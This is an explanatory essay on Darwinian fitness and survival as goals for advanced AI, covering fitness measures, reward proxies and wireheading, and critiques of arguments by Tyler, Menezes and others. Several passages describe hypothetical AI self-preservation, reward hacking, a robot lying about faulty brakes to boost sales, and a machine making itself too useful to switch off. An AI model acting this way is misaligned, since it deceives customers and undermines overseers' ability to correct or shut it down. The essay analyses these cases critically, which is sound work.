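# Darwinian fitness as an objective for advanced AI, and the limits of the evolutionary analogy

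## What is fitness, and how could it enter an AI system?

In the theory of natural selection, fitness measures how many descendants an organism, or a variant that many organisms carry, is likely to leave. Some writers have proposed survival or reproduction as a goal for advanced AI. Others expect competition among AI systems to favour whichever systems spread best, whether or not anyone chooses that goal for them. Both groups use the word "fitness", but they often mean different things by it.

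### Natural selection and its conditions

Charles Darwin compared nature with a breeder. A pigeon breeder changes the breed by choosing which birds mate. In the wild, hunger, predators, disease and cold have a similar effect, because they kill some animals before they can breed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* repeats one of Darwin's examples, in which wolves with longer legs catch more prey, avoid starving and leave long-legged pups, which do the same.

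The usual summary comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who in 1978 reduced the theory to three conditions:

- Variation: individuals differ in their bodies and behaviour.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals.
- Differential fitness: different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either at once or in later generations.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, finds this combination at the core of many rival formulations, but it does not handle every case neatly. If two variants leave the same number of offspring per parent but one breeds twice as fast, the faster one takes over, even though a simple count of offspring makes them equal. Differences in offspring can also arise by luck, which biologists call drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that selection requires the variation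 to cause the difference.

None of the conditions requires DNA. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies them to software as part of an argument that the outcome would be dangerous. AI agents differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new systems on old ones, and some systems spread further than others. Heredity in this broad sense requires only that each version resemble the one before it. Hendrycks defines an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates. One can accept that the conditions and this definition apply to AI systems and still doubt his forecast of danger.

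### Absolute, relative and inclusive fitness

Fitness concerns how many offspring an organism is likely to leave, so a very fit animal may never breed because of bad luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks. This view answers an old complaint that "survival of the fittest" is true by definition and explains nothing, which would be correct if "the fittest" simply meant "those that left the most offspring".

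*Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) compares the two basic ways biologists measure fitness. Absolute fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring per individual over one complete life cycle. Relative fitness concerns a variant's share of the population. If a variant makes up a fraction p of the population and has relative fitness w, and the population's average relative fitness is w̄, its expected share in the next generation is p × w / w̄.

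A type's absolute fitness can be high while its relative fitness is low, or the reverse. Suppose a population starts with 100 bacteria of type A, which leave 1.2 surviving offspring each on average, and 100 of type B, which leave 1.5. After one generation there are 120 of A and 150 of B, so A's share has dropped from 50% to 44%. After five generations there are about 249 of A and 759 of B, so A has more than doubled in number but fallen to about a quarter of the population. If the averages were instead 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, A would hold 60% of the population after one generation, even though it was on its way to extinction. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) match absolute fitness to questions about extinction and relative fitness to questions about whether a new mutation will displace its rivals.

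Two types of organism can average the same number of offspring and still multiply at different rates. If one leaves two offspring each generation and the other alternates between one and three, both average two, but after ten generations the first has 1,024 descendants and the second has 243. Growth also depends on how quickly organisms reproduce. A type that gives birth at a rate of 0.2 per day and dies at a rate of 0.1 leaves two offspring per lifetime, and its numbers grow by about 10% a day. If both rates double, it still leaves two per lifetime but grows about twice as fast. Smith and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that evolution maximises any one of these quantities. An engineer who wanted to give a machine "fitness" as a goal would have to pick one, and the choice would change what the machine did.

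A sterile worker in an insect colony helps others reproduce but has no offspring of its own, so its fitness is zero by the measures above. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained that such workers could evolve because selection acts on genes, and a gene can spread through copies of itself in relatives. Inclusive fitness takes this into account. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) sets out Hamilton's definition, which starts with an organism's own adult offspring, removes whatever is due to its neighbours' help or harm, and adds the organism's effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness (1 for a clone, 0.5 for a full sibling and 0.125 for a cousin).

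Hamilton's rule follows the same logic. Selection favours a helpful trait when r × b > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the reproductive success the recipient gains, and c is the reproductive success the helper loses.

Field biologists have seldom measured all three terms of Hamilton's rule. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, did so for birds in a valley near Sheffield. Long-tailed tits whose own nests have failed often feed another pair's chicks. Each helper adds about 0.292 to the number of sons from that brood who survive to join the breeding population (the team counted sons because most daughters leave the area). Multiplying this by the helpers' average relatedness to the brood, 0.16, gives a benefit of 0.047. A helper also spares the father some work, which improves his chances of breeding again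 and adds about 0.001. The total benefit of 0.048 exceeds the 0.029 that helpers lose by surviving less well, so the rule holds, even though many helpers feed unrelated chicks.

This accounting works only if each organism's reproductive success is a sum of parts, each caused by a single actor. Birch thinks that real populations rarely meet these conditions exactly, though they come close when selection is weak.

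### Reward, goals and proxies

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, describes goals in terms of reward. A program, called the agent, repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. The standard mathematics treats the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that an engineer supplies the machine's reward function, whereas what an animal finds rewarding traces back to evolution.

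A reward function can fail to capture what its designer wanted. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) discusses a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, an example from the researchers it criticises. They expected such a robot to learn perception, memory and even tact. Glukhov replies that it could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including pets and children.

A proxy is a goal that correlated with the objective, or with the selection criterion, in the past but can diverge from it. If every clean worktop in training was also empty, the robot might learn to pursue empty worktops and throw out the fruit bowl. Wireheading means producing the reward signal directly, without doing what the signal was meant to measure. For example, the robot might cover the camera that detects dirt.

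An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Staying switched on is instrumental for a kitchen robot, which cannot clean when it is off. Hendrycks expects many AI agents to develop self-preserving behaviour for this reason. A survival goal in the strict sense is terminal, so a robot that had one would try to go on existing even if there was nothing left to clean.

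### Criterion, objective and motive

Suppose a company makes delivery robots in several designs. It builds more of the designs that sell, bases next year's models on them, and stops making the rest. Lewontin's conditions all hold. The selection criterion, which is whatever determines which variants people or circumstances keep and copy, is sales. The robot itself doesn't need to contain any information about sales. It may have a map, a camera and a policy trained with rewards for delivering parcels on time.

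Fitness can shape a machine's behavior through selection alone, without being represented in the machine. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) describes an experiment in which simulated robots, in groups of eight, pushed food items to a wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the credit or share it among the other seven, and credit determined whose genome went into the next generation. The experiment ran for 500 generations under 25 combinations of relatedness (r) and cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b). Sharing spread whenever r exceeded c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Yet each robot's controller consisted of only 33 connection weights between a few sensors, two wheels and a switch for sharing, with no input for kinship and no representation of offspring.

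The criterion can also have nothing to do with biology. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, a network's fertility depends on how accurately it classifies test examples, and its offspring survive if the copied code still runs as a valid network.

Fitness becomes an objective when someone builds it into the training. Suppose the delivery company's engineers stop rewarding the robot for punctual parcels and give it one point for every new order for a robot of its design. Training now strengthens any behaviour that brings in orders, including prompt delivery and perhaps flattering customers or blocking a rival's robot on the pavement. Even then, the finished robot may not pursue orders. If customers in training tended to smile before they ordered, it may have learned to seek smiles, a proxy for orders.

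The motive is what the finished system actually pursues. A delivery robot has fitness as its motive if it chooses actions for their effect on how much its design is copied. Such a robot is a fitness-seeker, meaning any AI whose motive is to do well under the process that selects it, for instance by getting reward or being deployed. The motive could arise from training on orders. It might also arise in a robot whose engineers rewarded it only for delivering parcels on time, if the robot learned to model what keeps a design in production and acted on that.

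These cases can lead to different behavior when a customer asks whether the robot's brakes have a known fault. They do, and an honest answer will reduce sales. A robot whose motive is to deliver parcels safely tells the truth, even though sales decide the future of its design and even if its engineers once trained it on orders. A robot whose motive is to have its design copied lies if it expects the lie to work. The selection criterion then applies to both designs, and the lying one may sell better if buyers never find out.

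So we cannot infer a system's motive from its selection criterion without a further argument. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, examines one such argument for animals. It connects fitness, the quantity by which selection sorts traits, with utility, the quantity by which an agent in economics ranks its options. An organism that prefers what is biologically good for it will tend to do things that raise its fitness, and if its preferences are heritable, they should spread. Schulz grants that this will often produce some correlation between fitness and utility, but notes that in a cultural species a taste for what is popular or entertaining can spread even where it does its bearers no biological good.

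He sees a deeper difference in how the two processes search. Selection makes small improvements to what already exists, while the economist's agent surveys all its options and takes the best. For the delivery company, sales pressure alone can only improve robots model by model, but a robot with sales as its motive could work out a plan very different from anything earlier models had done.

### Reproduction, survival and homeostasis

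In everyday talk, people often use "survival" and "fitness" interchangeably, but a machine that pursued survival would behave differently from one that pursued fitness. An annual plant produces seeds and then dies. If only survival counted, making seeds would waste the plant's resources. A dormant seed, conversely, may stay alive in the soil for years without producing offspring.

Smith and colleagues use such seeds to show how the balance shifts. The best strategy is to germinate at once if every year is good. But if seedlings leave no offspring in drought years, a lineage whose seeds always germinate at once dies out in the first drought, so selection favours holding some seed back. The best amount to hold back depends on how fitness is measured. In their simulation of an empty habitat with one bad year in twenty, the expected growth rate peaked when about 80% of seeds germinated each year,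 but a new lineage was most likely to persist at a moderately low germination rate.

Homeostasis, which means keeping internal variables such as temperature or energy near set values, is a different kind of goal. Hamidi and Deacon describe a bacterium that regulates its acidity, temperature and water balance in order to replicate. Each of these variables has lethal limits, so the cell has to keep it within bounds rather than maximize it. They argue that a single reward cannot always express such a goal, for example gathering food while keeping the risk to survival within a limit. Homeostasis can also conflict with the other two goals, since breeding draws down an animal's reserves, and fleeing a predator may too.

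Measuring reproduction also requires deciding what counts as an individual. Smith and colleagues observe that when a yeast cell divides, one can count the birth of a cell or the growth of a colony. Similarly, one program running on a thousand delivery robots could be counted as a thousand individuals or as one.

Suppose the company offers to scrap a customer's old robot if the customer orders two new ones of the same design. A robot with reproduction as its goal would welcome the offer, because it would result in one more robot of its design. A robot with a survival goal would try to prevent the sale. A robot that sought only to keep its battery between 20% and 80% and its motor cool would be indifferent to the offer, because the offer itself changes neither.

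## Why have some writers proposed survival or fitness as a machine's goal?

Most writers who take survival seriously as a machine's goal have in mind a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field and might outlast its makers. Few buyers would want a simpler machine, such as a delivery robot, to resist being scrapped. Tim Tyler, who makes video essays on evolution and AI, comes close to endorsing the goal. Others only predict that machines will end up pursuing survival, and at least one of them fears it. Their predictions support giving machines this goal only if we also accept that we should build what we expect to get.

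### The persistence argument

Tyler starts from the biologist Richard Dawkins's phrase "God's utility function". A utility function assigns each outcome a number representing its utility. In *God's Utility Function*, Dawkins (1995) asked what a divine engineer would have been maximising if he had designed living things. A cheetah looks like a device for killing gazelles, and a gazelle looks like a device for starving cheetahs, so the two seem to come from rival gods. Dawkins answered that each animal's body promotes the survival of the DNA inside it.

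In *God's Utility Function*, a title taken from Dawkins, Tyler gives a different answer, the production of entropy. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless for work. Organisms take in concentrated energy as sunlight or food, use it to grow and breed, and give off heat and waste. Tyler follows a 1922 proposal by Alfred Lotka that living systems maximise this process. He also cites Roderick Dewar, who reasoned that a system changing at random tends to move into high-entropy states because there are more of them. Tyler prefers entropy to DNA because it explains about the same facts and also covers things that aren't alive, such as flames.

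But a more general principle need not be the one that determines which organisms selection favours. Suppose two strains of bacteria leave equally many offspring per cell, but one burns twice as much sugar to do it. The wasteful strain produces more entropy, but it will probably lose when sugar runs short. The two answers to what "God's utility function" is would also produce different machines. A machine with a survival goal would save fuel for later, while one that maximised its rate of entropy production would burn the fuel now. Tyler himself notes that organisms store energy as fat, which Dewar's mechanism cannot explain because it does not take the future into account.

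The case for installing it comes in a second essay, Tyler, in *Handicapped Superintelligence*, and it works about as well if we read nature's goal simply as lasting and spreading:

1. An agent that values anything besides nature's goal spends resources on it, or gives its enemies a weakness to exploit.
2. When two powerful agents with incompatible goals meet, one will probably drive out the other, and the agent with the extra values is more likely to lose.
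3. Our civilisation may one day meet such a rival, perhaps from another planet.
4. We want our civilisation to last.

These premises imply that we should hesitate to give a superintelligence other goals, such as obedience to humans. Tyler illustrates the first premise with a Superman film in which the villain discovers that Superman cares about people and attacks them to get at him. He adds that humans are poorly suited to space travel, so a machine that kept them around might stay on Earth, where a large meteorite could destroy everything.

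Tyler concludes only that we should think carefully before we modify nature's utility function. He concedes that a single agent in charge of everything could direct its own development and keep an arbitrary goal stable, and that we are unlikely to meet aliens soon.

The first premise overstates the disadvantage of having other values. A machine that cares about people has a strong reason to build defences, telescopes and spaceships, because people die if it loses. It can put nearly all its resources into defence while a threat lasts and return to its other aims afterwards. An enemy can coerce such a machine by taking hostages, but it can also coerce a machine with a survival goal by threatening to destroy it.

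Giving a machine a survival goal would not ensure that our civilisation lasts. If the machine defeated the aliens, it would survive, but it would have no reason to keep us once we became a burden. People would then lose whichever side won. Tyler's argument shows at most that a civilisation should be able to defend itself, which is a reason to make survival an instrumental goal.

### The wireheading argument

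Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, distinguishes two routes to superintelligence. Engineers can design a system and write its utility function themselves, as they did for chess programs. Alternatively, they can start a Darwinian process, in which nobody writes the function and the implicit goal of each type of system is to persist. Menezes argues that only the evolved systems would keep working:

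1. A superintelligence will find a way to change its own utility function, because by definition it can outwit any safeguard that a human designer builds.
2. A function that returns infinity in every situation yields more utility than any achievement in the world.
3. A designed superintelligence will therefore adopt such a function.
4. After that, no action makes any difference to its utility, so it does nothing.
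5. In an evolving population, there is pressure to persist, and it keeps the surviving systems active.

Menezes uses the example of the sliding-tile puzzle, in which a player shifts eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame until they are in order. A simple program solves it by searching a tree of possible moves. Its utility function assigns a high value to the ordered position and subtracts something for each step, so the program picks the shortest solution. Menezes then adds a branch in which the program rewrites its utility function to return infinity however the tiles are arranged. No other branch scores as high, so the program chooses that branch and leaves the puzzle unsolved.

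The example depends on which function scores the new branch. Let U be the original function and V its replacement. Replacing U with V leads to a state s in which the tiles are still scrambled and the program has used up a step, so U(s) is low. Menezes scores this branch as V(s), which is infinite, but the program still uses U when it chooses. A program whose goal is to order the tiles would therefore reject the rewrite for the same reason it rejects any other useless move.

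Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, make this point about an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, that wants paperclips. If it considers wanting thumbtacks instead, it will judge the change by how many paperclips would result, so it will usually keep its old goal. They also allow for wireheading. If an AI that seemed to want paperclips tampers with the memory unit that counts them, they conclude that its designers misunderstood its goal, which was always a high number in that unit. Menezes's first premise concerns only what a superintelligence could do. Whether it would want to depends on whether it values the tiles or the number, and an engineer can't settle that by definition.

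Even if Menezes is right, his argument doesn't support writing survival into a machine as its goal. A hand-written function that rewards survival is as easy to overwrite with infinity as one that rewards solving puzzles, so a machine designed to survive would fall idle too. On his account, competition within a population protects evolved systems by weeding out the idle ones. Survival is then a criterion for selection, and the systems selected might be pursuing food or status instead.

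Menezes does not recommend evolving a superintelligence. He thinks people could not control one, and he expects it to displace humans because its drive to persist would override everything else. He also argues that locking a designed AI's utility function is dangerous, because the longer the lock holds, the more time the AI has to start an evolutionary process of its own. He calls instead for research on consciousness and on evolutionary systems, although a reader who wanted superintelligence whatever the risk could take the paper as a reason to evolve it.

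### The inevitability argument

Both Menezes and Tyler assume that engineers can give a machine more or less any goal at the start. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a version of this idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares the thesis to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent.

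The most sweeping argument that machines will inevitably pursue survival is that every agent has one ultimate goal, to exist, which contradicts the orthogonality thesis. On this view, even a chess program plays chess in order to exist, because its makers would have scrapped it if it had played badly. Similarly, if an error removed every goal except existing from one of several superintelligences that make paperclips, it would stop spending steel and energy on paperclips, grow faster than the others and eventually replace them.

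This confuses a selection criterion with a motive, since nothing in the chess program refers to its own existence. The paperclip story also leaves out how the other machines would respond. They want paperclips in the future as well as now, so each has a reason to check its own code for errors and to stop defectors while they are still small. Even if a defector won, Bostrom's version of the orthogonality thesis would still hold, because it concerns which agents are possible, not which ones last.

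Miller and colleagues argue only against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They distinguish it from a weak version, which holds that each such pairing is possible in some environment.

One argument starts from the difficulty of making believable promises. Suppose an AGI would benefit if Alice treated it well, and it promises her a reward for doing so. Once she has done her part, it would lose something and gain nothing by rewarding her, so it won't. Alice foresees this and treats it badly, which leaves both worse off. The AGI could solve this by rewriting its utility function, where Alice can see it, so that breaking a promise greatly lowers its utility. It would choose this change even by the standard of its old goal, such as making paperclips, because it can make more of them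 if people trust it. This works only if the AGI cares how others treat it and they can observe at least part of its utility function.

How far the AGI goes depends on its rivals. If it is by far the most powerful agent around, it has no reason to change, and the orthogonality thesis holds in full. If it faces a few agents that it can't ignore, it changes somewhat. Miller and colleagues expect the largest change under what they call hyper-competition, where four conditions hold:

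- Many AGIs compete for scarce resources that they need to survive.
- An AGI that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies.
- All of them have the same technology.
- They do not coordinate to limit the competition.

Suppose each AGI devotes a share p of its utility function to influencing other agents, for instance by being a trustworthy ally, and the remaining 1 − p to its original goals. Each day the AGIs meet in random pairs, and an AGI with a higher p gets more resources from the meeting. If every AGI has a p of 0.5, one that moves to 0.51 gains more resources than the rest, and the others must raise their own p or run out. This repeats until p is close to 1 and almost nothing is left for the original goals, such as making paperclips.

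Dawkins describes the same kind of race among forest trees. If they all stayed short, each would get as much light while growing far less wood. But any tree that grew a little taller than the others would get more light, so they all end up tall.

Whether real competition among AI systems would push them toward pursuing survival depends on how people build and copy them. Even if it would, it wouldn't follow that engineers should install a survival goal. Unpainted steel bridges rust, so engineers paint them. If machines will come to pursue survival whatever anyone does, installing the goal only makes this happen sooner, and if people can prevent it, installing the goal causes an outcome they could have avoided.

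A developer might argue that rivals will build survival-seeking machines, and that its own machine must match them or lose. That would be a serious reason if the machine then worked for the developer. But a machine that values survival for its own sake would do so only as long as it helped the machine survive, so the developer may have created another competitor.

Miller and colleagues' model gives more reason to prevent hyper-competition than to prepare for it, because all the AGIs lose by the standard of their original goals. The paper compares them to the people of a starving city. Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, offers to free these people from the need to eat, but only the 70% who mutilate themselves most. Nearly everyone who accepts ends up close to death, and everyone would do better under a binding agreement to limit the injuries. AGIs could likewise agree on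 a maximum p, but Miller and colleagues doubt the pact would hold, since each AGI would be tempted to cheat.

The AGIs in this model converge on whatever utility function best helps them survive, which also isn't survival itself. Much of it consists of keeping promises and standing by allies. An AGI whose only goal was its own survival would make a poor ally, because it would break its word whenever that was safer. So even an engineer who accepted the model and wanted a machine that lasted would have a reason not to make survival its goal.

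### The open-endedness argument

Others have proposed survival as a goal because they want more inventive machines. Engineers usually tell a learning program what to maximise, but the route to a good solution may pass through stages that score badly, and a program that follows the score will then miss it. Biological evolution produced human intelligence without such a target. Some researchers therefore hope that letting programs live, copy themselves and die without a score will lead to open-endedness, a continuing supply of behaviour that nobody planned.

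Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with small neural networks on a row of cells. At each time step, a network has some chance of placing a mutated copy of itself in a neighbouring cell if that cell is empty. A network dies when it meets a condition the experimenters set for its game. The networks receive no reward, but those that live longer have more chances to copy themselves.

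In the simplest task, each network balances a pole on a cart and dies when the pole falls too far. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 time steps on average. Around the 225th network, the average jumped to 1,500 steps. Soon after the 300th, a network appeared that never dropped the pole, and its copies filled all 32 cells.

The results on old Atari games were odder. In the table-tennis game Pong, a network died if its opponent scored. The population evolved to keep its paddle still in a spot where the opponent, which followed fixed rules, returned the ball to the same place forever. In Space Invaders, winning ends the game and the network's life with it, so the networks shot every alien except one and then dodged its fire. In one version of Boxing, a network died as soon as it fell behind on points. The match also stopped if either boxer reached 100, so the networks that lasted longest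 stayed ahead without scoring too fast.

These solutions are inventive, and Schmidgall and Hays report the first one they found in each task instead of picking the best. But the networks found ways to avoid finishing the game. To make the play interesting to people, the experimenters added a metabolism, so a network starved unless it scored regularly. The Pong population then found a position from which it won points and never lost any. In the tank game BattleZone, the networks destroyed a median of 102 enemy vehicles, a score comparable to many of the best on record.

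A rule that eliminates a network unless it scores has much the same effect as a reward for scoring. The experimenters had built their objective into the conditions for survival, and they had to correct those conditions as other engineers correct a reward. One robot arm met its energy needs by whirling around until it touched every possible target. It moved precisely only after the experimenters made movement use energy.

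The experiments also did not stay open-ended. In the pole-balancing task, once immortal networks filled every cell in the row, no cell would become free for a new network. An environment that keeps changing might avoid this, but someone would have to design the changes or find a way to make them arise.

Even where the method worked, survival was only the selection criterion. The results support using selection to search for behaviour, and an engineer can find a good controller this way without wanting it to value its own existence.

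### The moral objection

Even if a survival goal helped a machine to last and made it inventive, we would still have to ask whether it was a good goal. The biologist T. H. Huxley took up the general question in an 1893 lecture, when many people looked to evolution for moral guidance. In *Evolution and ethics and other essays*, he grants that evolution may explain how our good and evil tendencies arose, but denies that it gives us any better reason than we had before to prefer the good ones. Huxley held that the "cosmic process", his name for evolution through the struggle for existence, has "no sort of relation to moral ends", and that society makes moral progress by combating it.

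Philosophers call the underlying problem the is-ought gap. Premises that only describe the world don't imply any conclusion about what anyone should do. "Machines that pursue survival will outlast the others" describes what will happen. It supports "we should build machines that pursue survival" only with an added value judgment, for example that whatever lasts longest is best.

That value looks hard to defend once it is stated openly. Dawkins describes digger wasps that paralyse a caterpillar by stinging each of its nerve centres, keeping it alive so that their larvae can eat fresh meat. If the caterpillar can feel, it suffers, but its suffering makes no difference to how well the wasp's genes spread. He adds that a gene that calmed gazelles before the killing bite would not spread unless calming them also helped the gene get passed on.

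The gap doesn't show that survival is a bad goal. A defender can correctly say that nothing good continues unless something survives to continue it, but this makes survival valuable as a means and leaves open what should survive.

Huxley had compared ethics to a garden that the gardener must keep defending against the plants that would grow there naturally. The philosopher John Dewey (1898), in *Evolution and Ethics*, accepted the comparison but pointed out that the gardener is part of nature too, and uses one part of it to control another. Dewey wrote that the "unfit is practically the anti-social", because fitness depends on conditions, and for human beings those conditions now include society, with its habits, demands and ideals.

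He imagined an early tribe debating whether to kill its sick and old members to gain an advantage in war. A wise leader might refuse, because caring for them would teach the tribe foresight and loyalty and so make it stronger. By the same reasoning, in a society that kept honest, helpful machines and scrapped the rest, a machine would have to be honest and helpful to spread.

Dewey's reply works only to the extent that society can see what a machine does and act on it, and buyers may never catch the robot that lies about its brakes. A very capable machine might also change the social conditions, by making itself too useful to switch off or by shaping what people want. Dewey's standard also treats whatever maintains the existing social conditions as best, so in a stable slave society it would have favoured those who upheld slavery.

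Even where his reply succeeds, the moral benefit comes from the ideals people use to decide which machines to keep. Engineers who trust those ideals can try to build machines that share them. A machine whose only goal was survival would follow those ideals for as long as people could enforce them.

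## Why did evolution not make fitness the goal of animals?

Natural selection has favored animals that reproduce more successfully for hundreds of millions of years, but it has not made reproductive success their goal. Animals, including people, seek food, sex, warmth and safety as ends in themselves. No one had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century.

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, presents the puzzle by imagining a creature that cares only about inclusive fitness. It would have sex only to reproduce, so unlike humans, it would have no use for contraception. It would eat because it had worked out that starving animals leave no offspring, and it would give up sweets once they did more harm than good. A grandmother of this species would look after her grandchildren until she became a net burden on the family,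 and would then kill herself.

Yudkowsky argues that a pure fitness maximiser is possible in principle. Some people object that a creature without hunger would starve, but he replies that it would eat as long as it knew it needed food to reproduce. He says it also wouldn't need curiosity if it knew that ancestors who investigated certain kinds of things had left more descendants.

His explanation for why evolution did not make fitness the goal of animals is mostly historical. Long before any animal could reason about distant consequences, brains learned from rewards such as the taste of sugar. An animal that ate apples in autumn stored fat, survived the winter and bred in spring, but it only had to like apples. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of what they already liked. Selection works by small changes, so it could not do what an engineer might have done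 at that point, which is to replace the old rewards with a single goal and a list of facts about how to achieve it.

History may not be the whole answer, because several economists have argued that wanting food for its own sake can be the better design.

### How a taste can correct a mistaken belief

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) models an individual that makes one choice in its life, whether to accept or reject an option such as eating food it has found. The individual survives long enough to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't. Sometimes the food is worth having (p is greater than q), and sometimes the danger of getting it outweighs the benefit (p is less than q).

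The animal can't observe p or q. It receives a noisy signal about each, such as the sight of a rival guarding the food or signs of a coming drought, and uses the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. This restriction is crucial to the model because it prevents the animal from treating one kind of evidence as more reliable than another.

Success gives the animal a utility of 1, and failure gives it 0. The act of eating gives it an additional utility y, whatever happens afterwards. If P and Q are its estimates of p and q, it eats when

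P + y > Q.

An animal with a y of 0 cares only about reproducing, so it eats only when it thinks eating will help it reproduce. One with a positive y also likes food for its own sake. Selection favours whichever y leads to the most reproductive success.

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that a y of 0 is best if the animal processes its signals flawlessly, and "generically only if" it does, meaning that any exception requires a coincidence. Let D = P − Q be the benefit the animal expects from eating. The animal is indifferent when D = −y, so the best y makes the true expected benefit zero at that point. An animal with faulty estimates could do without a taste for food if its errors happened to vanish exactly where D = 0, but we shouldn't expect that.

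Suppose an animal always underestimates the benefit of eating by 0.1. It finds some food and estimates its chance of success at 60% if it eats and 65% if it doesn't, so D is −0.05, but the true benefit is +0.05. If y is 0, the animal doesn't eat, and its chance of success is five percentage points lower than if it had. If y is 0.1, the left side of the inequality is 0.70, which exceeds 0.65, so it eats. The taste for food corrects every mistake of this kind. The animal also still refuses food when it should. If it estimates the benefit at −0.15, it doesn't eat, which is correct because the true benefit is −0.05.

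Now suppose the environment changes so that the underestimate disappears. Perhaps famines have ended, so skipping a meal no longer carries a risk that the animal used to overlook. It finds the same food and makes the same estimates of 60% and 65%, but now they are correct. With a y of 0.1 it still eats, which lowers its chance of success from 65% to 60%. It will make this mistake whenever the true benefit of eating lies between −0.1 and 0. Better information can't help, because the animal already knows that eating will harm its chances and eats anyway because it likes food. Its taste for food was a good proxy for reproductive success but is no longer a reliable one.

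In this model, an animal's taste for something makes up for what the animal fails to understand about that thing's contribution to reproduction, so the taste isn't simply proportional to the contribution. For example, an animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate taste for courtship.

The animal's average error can also be misleading. Suppose the true benefit of a meal is 0.1 + 0.5 × D when the animal estimates it as D. If most meals have a D of 0.6, the animal overestimates their benefit, which is really 0.4. But when D is −0.1, the true benefit is +0.05, so without a taste for food the animal would refuse some meals it should eat. The best y is 0.2, even though the animal overestimates the benefit of eating on average.

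The push should be stronger where the animal's own judgment is a poor guide. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking. People can't suppress it for more than a few seconds, presumably because they rarely have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea. They explain the fear of snakes in a similar way. Suppose a walk through a snake-infested swamp kills one person in 1,000 and leaves the others with no sign of danger, while a poisonous mushroom kills two in 1,000 and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but people who wrongly think it's safe will probably get sick and stop eating it, while people who are wrong about the swamp will keep crossing it until a snake bites them. A fear of snakes that persists when someone says the swamp is safe is therefore more useful than an equally persistent fear of mushrooms.

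The best push can also differ between two ways of getting the same food. A hunter may be quite good at judging the dangers of today's hunt but bad at judging the likelihood of a famine next year. Selection would then favour a stronger push to eat meat that is already there than to go hunting for it. In one of the paper's examples, the best pushes are 3/8 for the meat at hand and 1/8 for the hunt, although eating has the same average benefit in both situations. Selection could produce this difference by making it unpleasant to leave visible food uneaten, as people find when they sit next to a bowl of cashews.

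According to Samuelson and Swinkels, selection can change an animal's tastes more easily than it can improve its beliefs. A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, whereas built-in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require far more changes to the brain. Even a better general rule for interpreting signals wouldn't make tastes unnecessary. Suppose an animal knows exactly how likely it is to succeed if it eats, but its signal about going without is pure noise. For any single rule, a y of 0 is then best for only one value of q, and for every other value a taste or distaste for eating would help.

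### Combining ancestral and local information

In a preliminary draft, *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) treat the puzzle as a principal-agent problem. Economists use this term for cases such as a firm's owner (the principal) trying to get a manager (the agent), who knows more about the daily business, to serve the owner's interests. Here the principal is nature and the agent is the individual. "Nature" is a metaphor for trial and error over many generations, in which individuals with more useful tastes leave more descendants.

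The principal's information concerns facts that stay the same over evolutionary time, for example that fat is rich in energy. The individual's information is local, such as where the prey is today. The best action depends on both. The principal cannot tell the individual anything directly and can only choose its utility function. Rayo and Robson distinguish four scenarios, according to what the individual knows and whether its utility function can vary with local circumstances:

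| | Utility varies with local information | Utility does not vary with local information |
|---|---|---|
| Individual has the ancestral information | Valuing offspring alone is enough | Valuing offspring alone is enough |
| Individual lacks the ancestral information | Reward the best act in each situation | Value offspring, plus a taste for certain acts |

An individual that has all the information can value offspring alone and work out which acts produce them. If it lacks the ancestral information but its utility can respond to every local detail, its utility function can assign 1 to the best act in each situation and 0 to every other act. Such an individual is an automaton and never needs to understand why the act is best. Human utility responds somewhat to circumstances. For example, a cold drink is more pleasant on a hot day. But Rayo and Robson consider it unrealistic for utility to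 depend on every detail, because people constantly draw inferences and change their choices accordingly.

They think the bottom right cell describes humans best. Their proof assumes, among other things, that a higher value of the unknown state of the world makes more of every action worthwhile. Under these assumptions, valuing offspring and also having a suitable taste leads to the best choice that the combined information allows, while valuing offspring alone almost never does. An individual that valued only offspring would choose according to its local information, so its ancestors' experience would not affect how it acted.

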